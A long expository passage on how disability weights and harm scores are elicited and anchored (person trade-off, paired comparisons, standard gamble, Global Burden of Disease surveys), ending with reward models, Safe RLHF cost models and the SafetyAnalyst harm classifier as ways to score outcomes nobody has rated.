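In a *person trade-off*, respondents compare outcomes for other people by saying how many of one kind matter as much as a given number of another. If preventing 100 deaths matters as much as preventing 400 cases of blindness, blindness gets 100/400 = 0.25 times the weight of death. This assumes that twice as many cases matter twice as much, and that respondents consider only the size of the harm. Someone who thinks a health service should put saving lives first will give blindness a low weight, even if she thinks it is terrible to live with.

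People find it hard to name the number directly. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, which used the method to compare gains in length of life, therefore began with an easy choice between funding a programme that gives 100 people an extra year in full health and one that gives 100 people ten extra years. Follow-up questions narrowed down the point at which people were indifferent between the two programmes.

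*Population health equivalence* is a modified person trade-off in which respondents judge which of two programmes produces the greater overall health benefit. In the Korean survey, programme A prevented 1,000 deaths and programme B prevented N cases of a non-fatal illness. The illness's weight is 1,000/N at the N where the respondent judges the programmes equal. The survey moved N up or down a list of values from 1,500 to 10,000 until the respondent's choice changed. If she chose A when B prevented 3,000 cases, and B when it prevented 5,000, her weight lies between 1,000/5,000 (0.2) and 1,000/3,000 (0.33). The list would have had to reach 25,000 to find a weight of 0.04. Like the person trade-off, this method works only if people take the numbers seriously.

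### Choosing between two outcomes

A *paired comparison* is easier. The respondent reads short descriptions of two people and says which one is healthier. The Global Burden of Disease study, which produces the most widely used disability weights, has relied mainly on this question since its 2010 edition. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of four European countries that also relied mainly on it.

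One answer shows only which of two outcomes a person considers worse, so researchers have to estimate the distance between the outcomes from how often people agree. A common formula is z = Φ⁻¹(share), which converts the share of people who call one outcome worse into a distance on a normal curve. If 84 per cent say that A is worse than B, A and B are about one standard deviation apart, and if 50 per cent do, the distance is zero. This assumes that people disagree more about outcomes that are closer together in badness. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to anchor it to full health and death. They can use answers to other questions, or include "full health" and "being dead" among the outcomes that people compare, as Ock and colleagues did.

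A *discrete choice experiment* also asks for a choice between two options, but describes each by its level on several attributes, such as pain and difficulty walking. A common model is

ln [P(A is worse) / P(B is worse)] = Σ βₖ (Aₖ − Bₖ)

where Aₖ and Bₖ are the levels of attribute k, and βₖ is how much one level of it matters. Suppose β is 0.8 for pain and 0.4 for walking. If A has two more levels of pain and B has one more level of difficulty walking, the right-hand side is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, and the model predicts that 77 per cent of people will call A worse. It assumes that attributes add up, so that pain matters equally whether or not a person can walk.

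In *Dealing with the health state ‘dead’ when using discrete choice experiments*, about half of the respondents considered at least one health state worse than being dead. Disability weights can't represent this because they stop at 1, which is equivalent to death, and Ock and colleagues gave such states a utility of 0 in their standard gamble. A harm score with the same limit treats the worst suffering as no worse than death.

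### How much the method matters

In *Establishing disability weights for congenital pediatric surgical conditions*, Poenaru, Pemberton and colleagues (2017) gave the same people several of these tasks. They recruited 78 people in Kenya and 76 in Canada, mostly health workers, and asked about 15 untreated conditions that children are born with. These are the Kenyan results for a mild condition and a severe one (a blockage of the bowel).

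| Method | Undescended testes | Intestinal atresia |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Paired comparison, anchored to older global weights | 0.115 | 0.834 |
| Rating scale | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Paired comparison, anchored to time trade-off | 0.317 | 0.758 |
| Time trade-off | 0.419 | 0.732 |

Poenaru and colleagues warn that the ranking scores are not disability weights, because they show only a condition's position among the 15. Even excluding the ranking scores, the weight for undescended testes varies more than threefold. The two paired-comparison figures come from the same answers and differ only in the anchor.

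The methods that give the mild condition a lower weight also give the severe one a higher weight. Preventing one case of atresia is worth less than preventing two cases of undescended testes under time trade-off, but as much as preventing seven under paired comparisons anchored to the older weights. The difference may be partly because the time trade-off used a 60-year life and let people trade only in ten-year units, so the smallest harm anyone could report was a sixth of a life.

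The Korean results would change the council's decision. The Global Burden of Disease study's 2010 weight for a mild acute infection was 0.005. Ock and colleagues obtained 0.111 from paired comparisons alone, 0.208 from the standard gamble, 0.221 from the rating scale and 0.232 from paired comparisons combined with population health equivalence. With the 2010 weight, plan D loses 5 years and is the least harmful plan, but with any of the Korean weights it loses more than 100 years and is the most harmful.

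Weights vary as widely across the literature. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) compared 22 studies and found weights from 0.147 to 0.83 for severe depression and from 0.061 to 0.393 for severe gastroenteritis. Some of this variation comes from differences other than method. The 0.83 is for depression with psychotic features, and the studies also described the conditions differently and used different kinds of raters. The Kenyan and Korean comparisons are better evidence that the method matters.

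### Framing, scope and small risks

Two accurate descriptions of the same outcomes can produce opposite choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told two groups about a disease that would kill 600 people. In the first group, 72 per cent chose saving 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The second group chose between 400 certain deaths and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths. These are the same two options, but only 22 per cent took the certain one. A council could therefore make plan C look better or worse relative to plan A by choosing whether to describe both in terms of deaths or survivors.

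The order of questions can also affect people's answers. When an interviewer searches for a point of indifference, respondents may give an answer close to the first number offered. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* tried to control for this by giving its tasks in ascending order in one version of the questionnaire and descending order in another. Poenaru and colleagues gave everyone the tasks in the same order, with the time trade-off last, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the differences in their results.

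*Scope insensitivity* is a more serious problem for methods that trade off numbers of people. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) put population health equivalence questions to 37,318 people. Respondents should have chosen the disease-prevention programme more often when it prevented 10,000 cases than when it prevented 1,500, and more often for severe illnesses than for mild ones. Instead, about half chose it however severe the illness was, and the number of cases had only a weak effect. The typical weight is about 0.67 if half of respondents choose the programme at 1,500 cases, but 0.1 if half choose it at 10,000. The answers fit both weights, so they can't determine which is right.

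Nomura and colleagues set these answers aside and anchored their paired comparisons to responses from the 2010 global study, in which the choices did depend on severity. Where the Japanese weights fall between full health and death therefore depends partly on answers from people outside Japan. The question about programmes may have been too hard for the Japanese respondents. Inattention probably doesn't fully explain their answers, because when the survey repeated a paired comparison, 78 per cent of people gave the same answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random clicking.

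Standard gambles have a different problem, because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman modelled this in 1992 with the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. Suppose a respondent says that living with an illness is as good as a treatment with a 95 per cent chance of full health and a 5 per cent chance of death. The usual formula gives a utility of 0.95. But if she treats the 95 per cent chance as having weight w(0.95), her utility for the illness is

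0.95^0.61 / (0.95^0.61 + 0.05^0.61)^(1/0.61) = 0.969 / 1.222 ≈ 0.79

and the harm is about 0.21 instead of 0.05. She was reluctant to take the gamble partly because a 5 per cent risk of death felt more like 21 per cent, and the usual formula reads this reluctance as evidence that the illness is mild. For states so bad that people would accept less than about a one-in-three chance of full health, the correction works the other way and lowers the harm. (Whether a harm score should itself give small risks extra weight is a separate question about combining outcomes.)

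### Whom to ask

The public, patients and medical experts differ in how bad they rate the same condition. Haagsma and colleagues' 2014 review cites several studies in which patients rated their own condition as less bad than the public did, though others have disputed the finding. One explanation is that patients adapt, and another is that healthy people picture the day of the accident rather than ordinary life years later.

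If patients rate a disability as less bad than the public does, using their answers makes saving disabled people's lives count for more, but it makes preventing disability look less worthwhile. Suppose the public gives paralysis a weight of 0.5 and people who are paralysed give it 0.1. Preventing a case that would last 40 years then saves 20 healthy years by the public's weight, but only 4 by the patients'. Saving the life of someone who is already paralysed and has 40 years to live gains 20 healthy years by the public's weight and 36 by the patients'.

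Early studies mostly asked experts. Ten medical experts valued 483 health states, nearly all on a rating scale, for a global set of weights published in 1996. Experts know how an illness usually develops, but their judgements can differ from those of the people they serve. In Burkina Faso, members of the public gave diabetes a weight of 0.49 and paraplegia 0.42, while health professionals gave them 0.34 and 0.55. A study in Zimbabwe found a correlation of only 0.32 between the two groups' rankings. Turner and colleagues note that the Global Burden of Disease study has since switched to surveys of the general population.

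We think it is better to ask each group about what it knows. Experts can forecast the course of an illness, and patients can help describe what living with it is like. The public can then weigh the illness against other harms, since they face the risks and pay for the programmes. This doesn't settle the case of the contented paralysed man, since a member of the public who learns that he has adapted will still judge the harm by her own theory of welfare.

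### Whether people give the same answer twice

Most surveys ask each question only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many dependents they had. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, respondents gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time for controversial pairs. Someone who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time will give two different answers about 24 per cent of the time when asked the same question twice, if the answers are independent.

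People seem to answer inconsistently mainly when they find the decision close. A person's answers were less stable when a model fitted to them gave the two patients similar priority. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and when shown a window to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2 per cent of the time.

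Respondents' general approach also shifted between sessions. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to few answers, since even models of simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89 per cent. Still, we can learn less about a person from a single session than people who run surveys usually assume.

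Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and models fitted to sessions further apart agreed less. Some participants seemed to simplify their approach over time by considering fewer features, while others varied with no clear pattern. The true rate of changed answers may be higher, because more than 800 others who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, and those who stayed were probably more careful.

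Keswani and colleagues ask which answer an AI system trained on people's choices should follow when a person's answers change. If the change is due to tiredness, averaging the answers is sensible. If the person has thought about the problem and changed her mind, there is more reason to follow the later answer, and averaging it with the earlier one gives a view she never held. The choices alone don't show which has happened, so a survey would have to ask people why they changed their answers.

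### What a forced choice records

Some people waver because they don't think the two outcomes can be compared. A resident may be unable to say whether losing her sight is worse than losing her brother. If she found them equally bad, receiving $100 along with the loss of her brother should make that outcome less bad than losing her sight. But she may be just as unsure after the $100 is added, which suggests that she finds the outcomes hard to compare rather than equal.

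When a survey requires a choice, undecided people have to pick an answer too. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested how they pick. Two groups were given 15 choices between kidney patients, and one group could also answer "flip a coin". That group used the coin for 275 of its 930 answers, or 30 per cent. Among its other answers, 89 per cent favoured the more popular patient. If each coin flip counts as half a vote for each patient, the figure falls to 77 per cent. In the group that had to choose, it was 83 per cent. So when undecided people are forced to choose, they seem to favour the more popular patient more often than chance would predict, but less often than decided people do.

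McElfresh and colleagues describe several reasons for indecision. The options may be too similar, both may be unacceptable, or each may be better in a different respect. A forced choice records all of these as a preference, and if the group splits evenly, a fitted scale will give the two outcomes the same harm score. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that a person who can't compare two options may choose one today and the other tomorrow if she has to answer. A system that learns from her choices will then model her as partly irrational. They argue that such a system should allow for incomplete preferences.

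We would let raters answer "I can't compare these" as a separate option from "these are equally bad". If language models replaced the human raters, we would get fewer "can't compare" answers, since *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that the models it tested expressed indecision less often than people did.

### Whether to correct the answers

If we know that people overweight small risks, it seems negligent to use their standard-gamble answers uncorrected. Suppose a resident would accept at most a 1 per cent risk of death to avoid living with plan D's illness for the rest of her life. Without correction, the weight is 0.01, which gives plan D a harm of 10 years, the lowest of any plan. Correcting her answer with the 1992 function raises the weight to about 0.09 and the harm to about 90 years, the highest of any plan.

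The best evidence for correction comes from Lipman, Brouwer and Attema's *QALYs without bias?* (2019). They measured probability weighting, loss aversion and the value people place on extra years of life, then used the results to correct both standard-gamble and time trade-off answers for three health states. The two methods had given significantly different weights, and the correction removed the differences. We would expect this if both methods measure the same judgement and distort it in different ways, but it isn't proof, because two methods can agree and still share an error. The result also gives little support to correcting everyone with γ = 0.61, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated from 25 graduate students' choices about money.

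The case against correction is that it may remove something people care about. The adjusted figure is what the respondent would have said if she had followed expected utility theory. The adjustment helps her if she mistakenly gave extra weight to the chance of death, but it replaces her judgement with the analyst's if she thinks a risk of dying is bad in a way that an average doesn't capture. Her answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

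One reasonable standard is whether the respondent would accept the correction after seeing what her answers imply. Most people who ignored the difference between 1,500 and 10,000 cases would probably agree that 10,000 is worse if someone pointed it out. Fewer might agree that their fear of a 1 per cent risk of death was a mistake. A survey can ask respondents whether they accept the correction. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* did something similar when respondents chose the programme with the smaller health gain. It paused the questions and let them reconsider. If a survey is already complete, the analyst can calculate the score with and without the correction and tell the council whether the choice of plan depends on it.

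## Turning comparisons into a numerical scale

To turn thousands of paired comparisons into a weight for plan D's illness, researchers first estimate the distances between outcomes from how often people disagree about them, then anchor the resulting scale to full health and death. The choice of anchor can change which plan looks best.

### From shares to gaps

Suppose each outcome i has a fixed badness hᵢ, but a rater who judges it perceives hᵢ plus a random error, which changes from one judgement to the next. She says that i is worse than j whenever i seems worse to her at that moment. Economists call this a *random-utility model*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, and we take the standard deviation of the difference between two errors as the unit, then

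P(i judged worse than j) = Φ(hᵢ − hⱼ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the *probit* model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s. The main alternative is the *Bradley–Terry* model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(i judged worse than j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(hᵢ − hⱼ))

It assumes a slightly different distribution of errors. Its unit is smaller, so its scores come out about 1.7 times as large, but the two models usually make similar predictions. (Reward models are mostly neural versions of Bradley–Terry.)

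Suppose people judge outcome a worse than b in 84 per cent of choices, and b worse than c in 69 per cent. Since Φ(1.0) is 0.84 and Φ(0.5) is 0.69, the probit gaps are 1.0 and 0.5. If we set c at 0, b is at 0.5 and a is at 1.5, so the probit model predicts that people will judge a worse than c in Φ(1.5) = 93 per cent of choices. Bradley–Terry predicts 92 per cent. We haven't used any direct comparisons of a and c, so we can test both models by checking these predictions against people's actual choices.

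If the observed figure were 80 per cent, a would seem closer to c than to b, even though people mostly judge b worse than c. This might happen if people compare a and b by how painful they are, but a and c by how disabling they are, in which case no single scale fits all three. A figure of 99 per cent would imply a gap of 2.3 instead of 1.5. People would then make smaller errors when comparing a and c than when comparing the other pairs, perhaps because those two descriptions are easier to compare.

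With hundreds of outcomes, different chains of comparisons imply different gaps, so researchers fit all the scores at once. They choose the scores that make the observed answers as probable as possible. This means maximising the *likelihood* L, usually through its logarithm:

ln L = Σ nᵢⱼ ln P(i judged worse than j)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of times people judged i worse than j. If 84 of 100 people judge a worse than b, a gap of 0.5 gives a log-likelihood of −49.8, a gap of 1.0 gives −44.0 and a gap of 2.0 gives −62.5, so 1.0 fits best of the three. Suppose we have 100 judgements for each pair, and a is judged worse than c in 80 of them. The best-fitting gap falls to 0.76 between a and b, and to 0.31 between b and c. The model then predicts that 78 per cent of people judge a worse than b, 62 per cent judge b worse than c and 86 per cent judge a worse than c, but the observed shares are 84,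 69 and 80 per cent. If the model were correct, a mismatch this large would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. An analyst who looks only at the fitted scores won't notice it.

The method can score two outcomes on the same scale even if nobody compared them directly, as long as other comparisons connect them. If everyone judges one outcome worse than all the others, the method can't give it a finite score, because raising its harm score always makes the observed judgments more likely.

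### What the comparisons cannot fix

Both formulas contain only differences between scores. If we add 10 to every score, the predictions stay the same, so we can't determine from the answers where zero is.

Comparisons can't fix the unit either, because the unit is the typical size of people's errors. If a second group of raters has the same values but makes errors half as large, it will judge that a is worse than b 98 per cent of the time, and the fitted gap will be 2.0 instead of 1.0. So raw scores from an attentive group and a distracted one can't be compared, even if both groups hold the same views about illness.

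A deeper problem is that consistency of choice may not measure the size of a difference. Nearly everyone will say that a year of fatigue with a stubbed toe is worse than the same year without one. If 98 per cent do, the probit gap is 2.05. People disagree much more about whether blindness is worse than deafness, and if 60 per cent say it is, the gap is 0.25. The model then treats the stubbed toe as about eight times as important as the difference between blindness and deafness. The toe is a small harm, but people agree about it because it clearly makes the year worse. The model can exaggerate the gaps between mild, moderate and severe forms of one disease for the same reason, since their descriptions often differ only in degree.

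An experiment in South Korea may have run into this problem. Ock and colleagues used "full health" and "being dead" as anchors, and also included a description from a standard questionnaire of someone with no problems in walking, self-care, usual activities, pain or mood. That description should have a weight close to 0, but it got 0.116. If plan D gave all 1,000 residents a year with none of these problems, this scale would count a loss of 116 years. This is probably because people who see the words "full health" choose them over almost any other description, even an equivalent one.

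Ock and colleagues nevertheless chose this scale as the best of the four they tried, because it was simple, spread the weights most evenly and correlated well with the global weights. None of these criteria tests the anchor. The correlation, for example, would stay the same if we doubled every weight or added 0.1 to each.

### From ten experts to 30,000 members of the public

The Global Burden of Disease study is the fullest example of this procedure. For its 1996 weights, ten experts used person trade-off questions to value 22 indicator conditions, then placed the other health states relative to those. Turner and colleagues describe two forms of the person trade-off question, one of which compared extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people who had a disabling condition. Critics objected to the method, to the small size of the panel and to the fact that it did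 not include the people whose health the study measured.

For the study's 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) started again with a survey of 30,230 members of the public, reported in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*. Of these, 13,902 took part in household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 answered an open web survey. The web survey reached 167 countries, but 44 per cent of its respondents came from the United States and 93 per cent had some higher education.

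The descriptions avoided medical terms, and the question was deliberately about health and not about how well a person's life was going, because the same loss of health may do more damage to someone's life in a country without disability insurance. Salomon and colleagues thought that judgements of health would also vary less between cultures. They fitted a probit model to 379,492 answers about 220 states. In each row of the data, the state that the respondent called healthier has the value 1, the other state −1 and all the rest 0, so each row represents a difference between two scores. (Reversing the signs of the fitted scores turns them into measures of harm.)

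They then fitted the model separately for each survey. The scores from every survey except Bangladesh's correlated at 0.9 or higher with the scores from the pooled data. Bangladesh's correlation was 0.75, and its answers were the noisiest. This is good evidence that people in very different places order illnesses in similar ways, although including each survey's own answers in the pool raises the correlations somewhat.

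### The anchoring step

To anchor the scale, Salomon and colleagues used the population health equivalence question, which asks whether preventing 1,000 deaths or a larger number of non-fatal cases does more good. They asked it about 30 states, and the answers gave each of those states a weight w between 0 and 1. They then fitted a straight line between the probit scores and a transformed version of the weights:

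h = a + b ln[w / (1 − w)]

Once a and b are known, the formula converts any probit score into a weight. (A final averaging step, which allows for differences between the surveys, raises the smallest weights a little.) The logarithm keeps every weight between 0 and 1, but it also makes equal gaps in h represent unequal amounts of health. If b is 1, raising h by one unit raises a weight from 0.02 to 0.05, or from 0.40 to 0.64. The same degree of agreement between raters corresponds to 0.03 of a healthy year at the mild end of the scale and 0.24 in the middle. Salomon and colleagues therefore don't treat the probit gaps as amounts of harm.

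Plan D shows how much depends on the anchor. Suppose a very mild reference illness has a probit score of 0, plan D's illness scores 1 and a severe reference illness scores 4. Two teams use these scores and give the severe illness a weight of 0.5, so they differ only in the weight they give the very mild one.

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the very mild reference illness | 0.01 | 0.02 |
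| Resulting weight of plan D's illness | 0.031 | 0.051 |
| Healthy years lost under plan D | 31 | 51 |
| Rank of plan D among the four plans | Least harmful | Most harmful |

No respondent changed her mind about plan D's illness, but the result depends on whether a different illness has a weight of 0.01 or 0.02, a difference the anchoring question can barely detect. The European survey, which copied the 2010 protocol, offered at most 10,000 non-fatal cases, so it couldn't measure weights below 0.1. Separating 0.01 from 0.02 would have required offering between 50,000 and 100,000 cases. Almost half of the 2010 weights are below 0.1, so those weights depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

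The Korean survey shows the same effect in real data. The mildest state, a slight loss of distance vision, had a weight of 0.084 when the anchors were full health and death. When Ock and colleagues anchored the same comparisons to population health equivalence answers, its weight rose to 0.234, and the weights of all 220 states shared with the global study were between 0.2 and 0.5.

### The European replication

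Haagsma and colleagues repeated the study in 2013 with 255 health states and 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Their samples matched each country's population aged 18 to 65 by age, sex and education, whereas the earlier study used web volunteers.

The answers were fairly consistent. The survey showed some people the same pair twice, and they gave the same answer 75 per cent of the time when the two states appeared in the same order and 73 per cent when the order was reversed. Individual answers may therefore contain a lot of error, but much of it averages out over so many people. Correlations between the fitted scores for any two countries ranged from 0.855, for Italy and the Netherlands, to 0.944.

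The anchoring question largely failed, as it later did in Japan. Raising the number of non-fatal cases prevented from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share who chose that programme by only 12 percentage points among people with the least education, 16 in the middle group and 19 among those with the most. Suppose each person would switch programmes at some number of cases, and the logarithms of these numbers are normally distributed. A rise in the share from 42 to 58 per cent would then mean that about a third of people had a switching point more than 110 times larger or smaller than the median. It seems more likely that many people answered at random, which is also Haagsma and colleagues' explanation. The choices hardly varied with the severity of the illness either.

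Haagsma and colleagues therefore used the 2010 weights to set the new scale. The new survey shared 172 states with the 2010 study. They plotted each shared state's new probit score against its 2010 weight, after the logarithmic transformation, and fitted a smooth curve through the points. The curve gave a weight for every state, including the new ones. The weights ranged from 0.004, for mild anaemia and a slight loss of distance vision, to 0.677, for severe multiple sclerosis.

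For 82 per cent of the shared states, the European weight fell inside the uncertainty interval of the 2010 weight. The method partly guarantees this agreement, because the curve was chosen to pass as close as possible to the 2010 weights. Haagsma and colleagues say that their study adds no new information about how non-fatal illness compares with death. The agreement is evidence about the order and relative spacing of the illnesses, and it would have been about as close if every 2010 weight had been twice as high as it should have been.

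For the next set of global weights, *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) pooled the European comparisons with the earlier ones and again anchored them to the 2010 answers about deaths and cases. Those answers came only from the web survey, because the people interviewed at home in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania were not asked the question. The 2010 web respondents paid more attention than the Europeans to the number of cases and the severity of the illness, which was a good reason to prefer their answers. But the position of every illness between full health and death now depends on a self-selected and unusually well-educated group.

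### Objections and replies

Some critics said the descriptions left out important parts of living with an illness. The 2010 description of complete deafness didn't mention trouble communicating or relating to other people, and the descriptions of spinal injuries didn't mention incontinence. Salomon and colleagues accepted this and revised 30 descriptions for the 2013 edition. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215, and the weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296. The revision resolves the objection for those states, but it also shows how much a weight can depend on the wording of the description. Adding one detail to the description of deafness moved its weight from just below plan D's threshold of 0.04 to more than five times the threshold.

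Other results look wrong even with a fuller description. In the European study, profound intellectual disability had a weight of 0.213, lower than any of the four weights for acute or chronic back pain. Haagsma and colleagues suggest that respondents may not think of a person with an intellectual disability as ill, so they judge that person the healthier of the two being compared. If so, the weight reasonably reflects respondents' judgments about health but is a poor measure of harm. A council that uses these weights as harm scores should check the states where health and welfare are likely to differ most.

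The longest dispute is about whether one set of weights can serve the whole world. Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, argue that it can't. They accept that the 2010 surveys improved on the 1996 panel, but say that the weights still don't match the preferences of poor communities. Their main example is *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016), which surveyed a low-income area of Cape Town. According to Abdi and colleagues, its weights differed significantly from the global ones. They also cite a study of hospital treatments in India in which changing the set of weights changed the size of the estimated benefits, and therefore the ranking by cost-effectiveness. They say that a single DALY figure gives policymakers a contested value judgement presented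 as an epidemiological fact.

Salomon and colleagues reply by pointing to the high correlation between countries. Both sides can be right, because a high correlation still allows large differences in individual weights. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, surveyed 3,994 Dutch people. Across the 140 states also covered by the European study, the Dutch and European weights had a rank correlation of 0.942, but 76 of the Dutch weights (54 per cent) fell outside the European uncertainty intervals. They conclude that Dutch preferences differ from those of other Europeans. This may be true, but the two studies also used different anchors. The Dutch weights come from a curve fitted to the 2013 global weights, and the European ones from a curve fitted to the 2010 weights.

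We think the objection applies most strongly to the anchor. The surveys give good evidence that people in many countries order illnesses similarly, but very little that they would make the same trade between illness and death, because most were never asked or gave answers researchers couldn't use. A country could keep the global comparisons and collect its own anchor at modest cost, since the straight-line version has only two unknowns, a and b. For a decision like plan D's, it should interview people face to face about several mild illnesses, using numbers large enough to measure weights below 0.1. Haagsma and colleagues consider time trade-off and standard gamble questions for this purpose, but doubt that either would work in a web survey of the general public.

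### Which weights are in use

The latest versions of the global set are based on answers from more than 60,000 people, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Some countries have their own sets, which can be old. Dutch national studies were still using weights from 1997 when Haagsma and Charalampous published theirs.

Some countries have their own sets of weights, and these can be old. When Haagsma and Charalampous published theirs, Dutch national studies still used weights from 1997.

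For the 2021 edition of the global study, Santomauro, Erskine and colleagues (2025), in *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, describe weights from the same surveys and the same kind of anchoring question. Their figures also suggest that many of the 2013 weights have not changed. They give autism without intellectual disability a weight of 0.169, and combine it with the weight for each level of intellectual disability by multiplication. Using the 2013 weight of 0.200 for profound intellectual disability gives

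1 − (1 − 0.169) × (1 − 0.200) = 0.335

and the published figure is 0.336. The other four levels match to three decimal places.

Even within the global set, the choice of edition can matter to the council. One health state in the study is an uncomplicated disease that requires daily medication and causes some worry, which plausibly describes plan D's illness. Its weight was 0.031 in the 2010 edition and 0.049 in the 2013 edition, although the description and the anchoring answers were the same. Plan D would lose 31 years under the first weight and 49 under the second, which would move it from the least harmful plan to the most harmful. The uncertainty intervals, 0.017 to 0.050 and 0.031 to 0.072, both include the threshold of 0.04, so the council can't settle the choice with either edition.

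## Scoring outcomes that nobody has rated

The council could look up a weight for plan D's illness, even though two editions listed different ones. Most outcomes that a world model predicts have no published weight. The Global Burden of Disease surveys cover a few hundred states of health, but a forecast for the town might include a year in which the schools close, a third of the shops fail and the hospital loses half its nurses. A world model can produce new outcomes like this faster than anyone can read them, so the harm score has to come from a rule that assigns a number to any description, even one that no rater has seen.

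Developers have built rules for scoring outcomes that nobody has rated by training a neural network on comparisons, by adding up the listed effects of an action, and by asking people to judge futures that a world model simulates.

### Training a reward model

The scales in the last section gave each outcome its own fitted number. A reward model instead computes each score with a neural network h(x; θ), where x is the description of an outcome and θ is the network's adjustable parameters. All outcomes share these parameters, so training on a judgement about one outcome also changes the scores of others. If raters keep saying that fatigue with pain is worse than fatigue alone, training will probably raise the scores of other descriptions that mention pain, including ones that nobody has compared.

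When developers score a language model's answers, x is the user's request followed by the answer. They usually start from a network that already predicts text, and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. A rater then compares two answers to the same request. The network scores both, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a probability p that the rater will call the first answer worse, and the loss for that comparison is

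loss = −[μ ln p + (1 − μ) ln(1 − p)]

Here μ is 1 if the rater called the first answer worse, 0 if she called the second worse, and 0.5 if she found them equal. Suppose the network gives the two answers harm scores of 2 and 1, so that p is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater called the first answer worse and 1.31 if she called the second worse. Training repeatedly adjusts θ slightly to lower the total loss. This tends to raise the scores of answers that raters called worse, with larger changes when the prediction was further off.

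Like the earlier scales, these scores have no natural zero, so two answers that score 3 and 2 might both be harmless. Safe RLHF, a method that researchers at Peking University published in 2023, supplies a zero by asking for more information. Raters say which of two answers is more helpful, separately say which is more harmful, and label each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harm judgements train a *cost model*, C, whose loss for each pair is

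loss = −ln σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − Σ ln σ(s·C)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the sum runs over the two answers, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. Suppose both answers are unsafe. Costs of 0.5 and −0.5 fit the comparison exactly as well as costs of 2.5 and 1.5, but the second term favours the latter because both are above zero.

Because the two models are separate, a useless refusal can score badly for helpfulness without counting as harmful. But a score of zero from the cost model marks the point at which raters stop calling an answer safe, not the absence of harm. Adding these costs up like lost years of health would be a mistake, because enough safe answers, each with a negative cost, would cancel out a dangerous one.

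### Adding up listed effects

A reward model gives a score without showing which consequences produced it. *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides whether a language model should comply with a user's request by listing the consequences and then scoring the list. One small language model lists who might suffer if the AI complied, what might harm them and what the effects would be, and another lists the benefits in the same way. The small models also label each effect by likelihood (low means under 30 per cent, high means over 70), by severity on a four-level scale, and by whether it is immediate. They learned by imitating lists that five larger models wrote for about 19,000 requests.

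The harm score is a sum over all the effects:

H = Σ ± W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(severity) × d

Harms add to the score and benefits subtract from it. W(action) depends on the type of harmful action, such as fraud or defamation, and d reduces the weight of benefits and of delayed effects. Li and colleagues fitted the formula's 28 adjustable weights to 500 requests that people or language models had labelled harmful or benign. A request that scores above zero counts as unsafe. "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" scores −0.05. The largest harm, to possible victims of fraud, adds 0.21. The three largest benefits, such as businesses learning to protect themselves, each subtract 0.13. A stricter company could raise the weight on deception so that the same request counts as unsafe.

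The main measure was F1, which is 100 for a perfect classifier and falls when the classifier misses unsafe requests or flags safe ones. SafetyAnalyst averaged 81.2 across about 17,000 test requests. GPT-4 averaged 81.6, and WildGuard, the best of the specialised systems compared with SafetyAnalyst, averaged 71.7. Nearly all of SafetyAnalyst's lead over WildGuard comes from one collection that supplies 55 per cent of the requests, and WildGuard scored higher on most of the other collections.

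Anyone can inspect the fitted weights, and as measures of harm they look strange. Low-likelihood effects have almost no weight. The top three levels of severity have the same weight, although they range from harm that is reversible with effort to catastrophe. Defamation has a higher weight than harm to children. No weight depends on the kind of effect, so a death and a bout of anxiety can count equally if their other labels match. Plan C, with its 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone in town dies, would score as nearly harmless. The likely reason for these weights is that each of the 500 labels was only "harmful" or "benign", so the weights had to sort requests into two groups but didn't have to measure how bad anything is.

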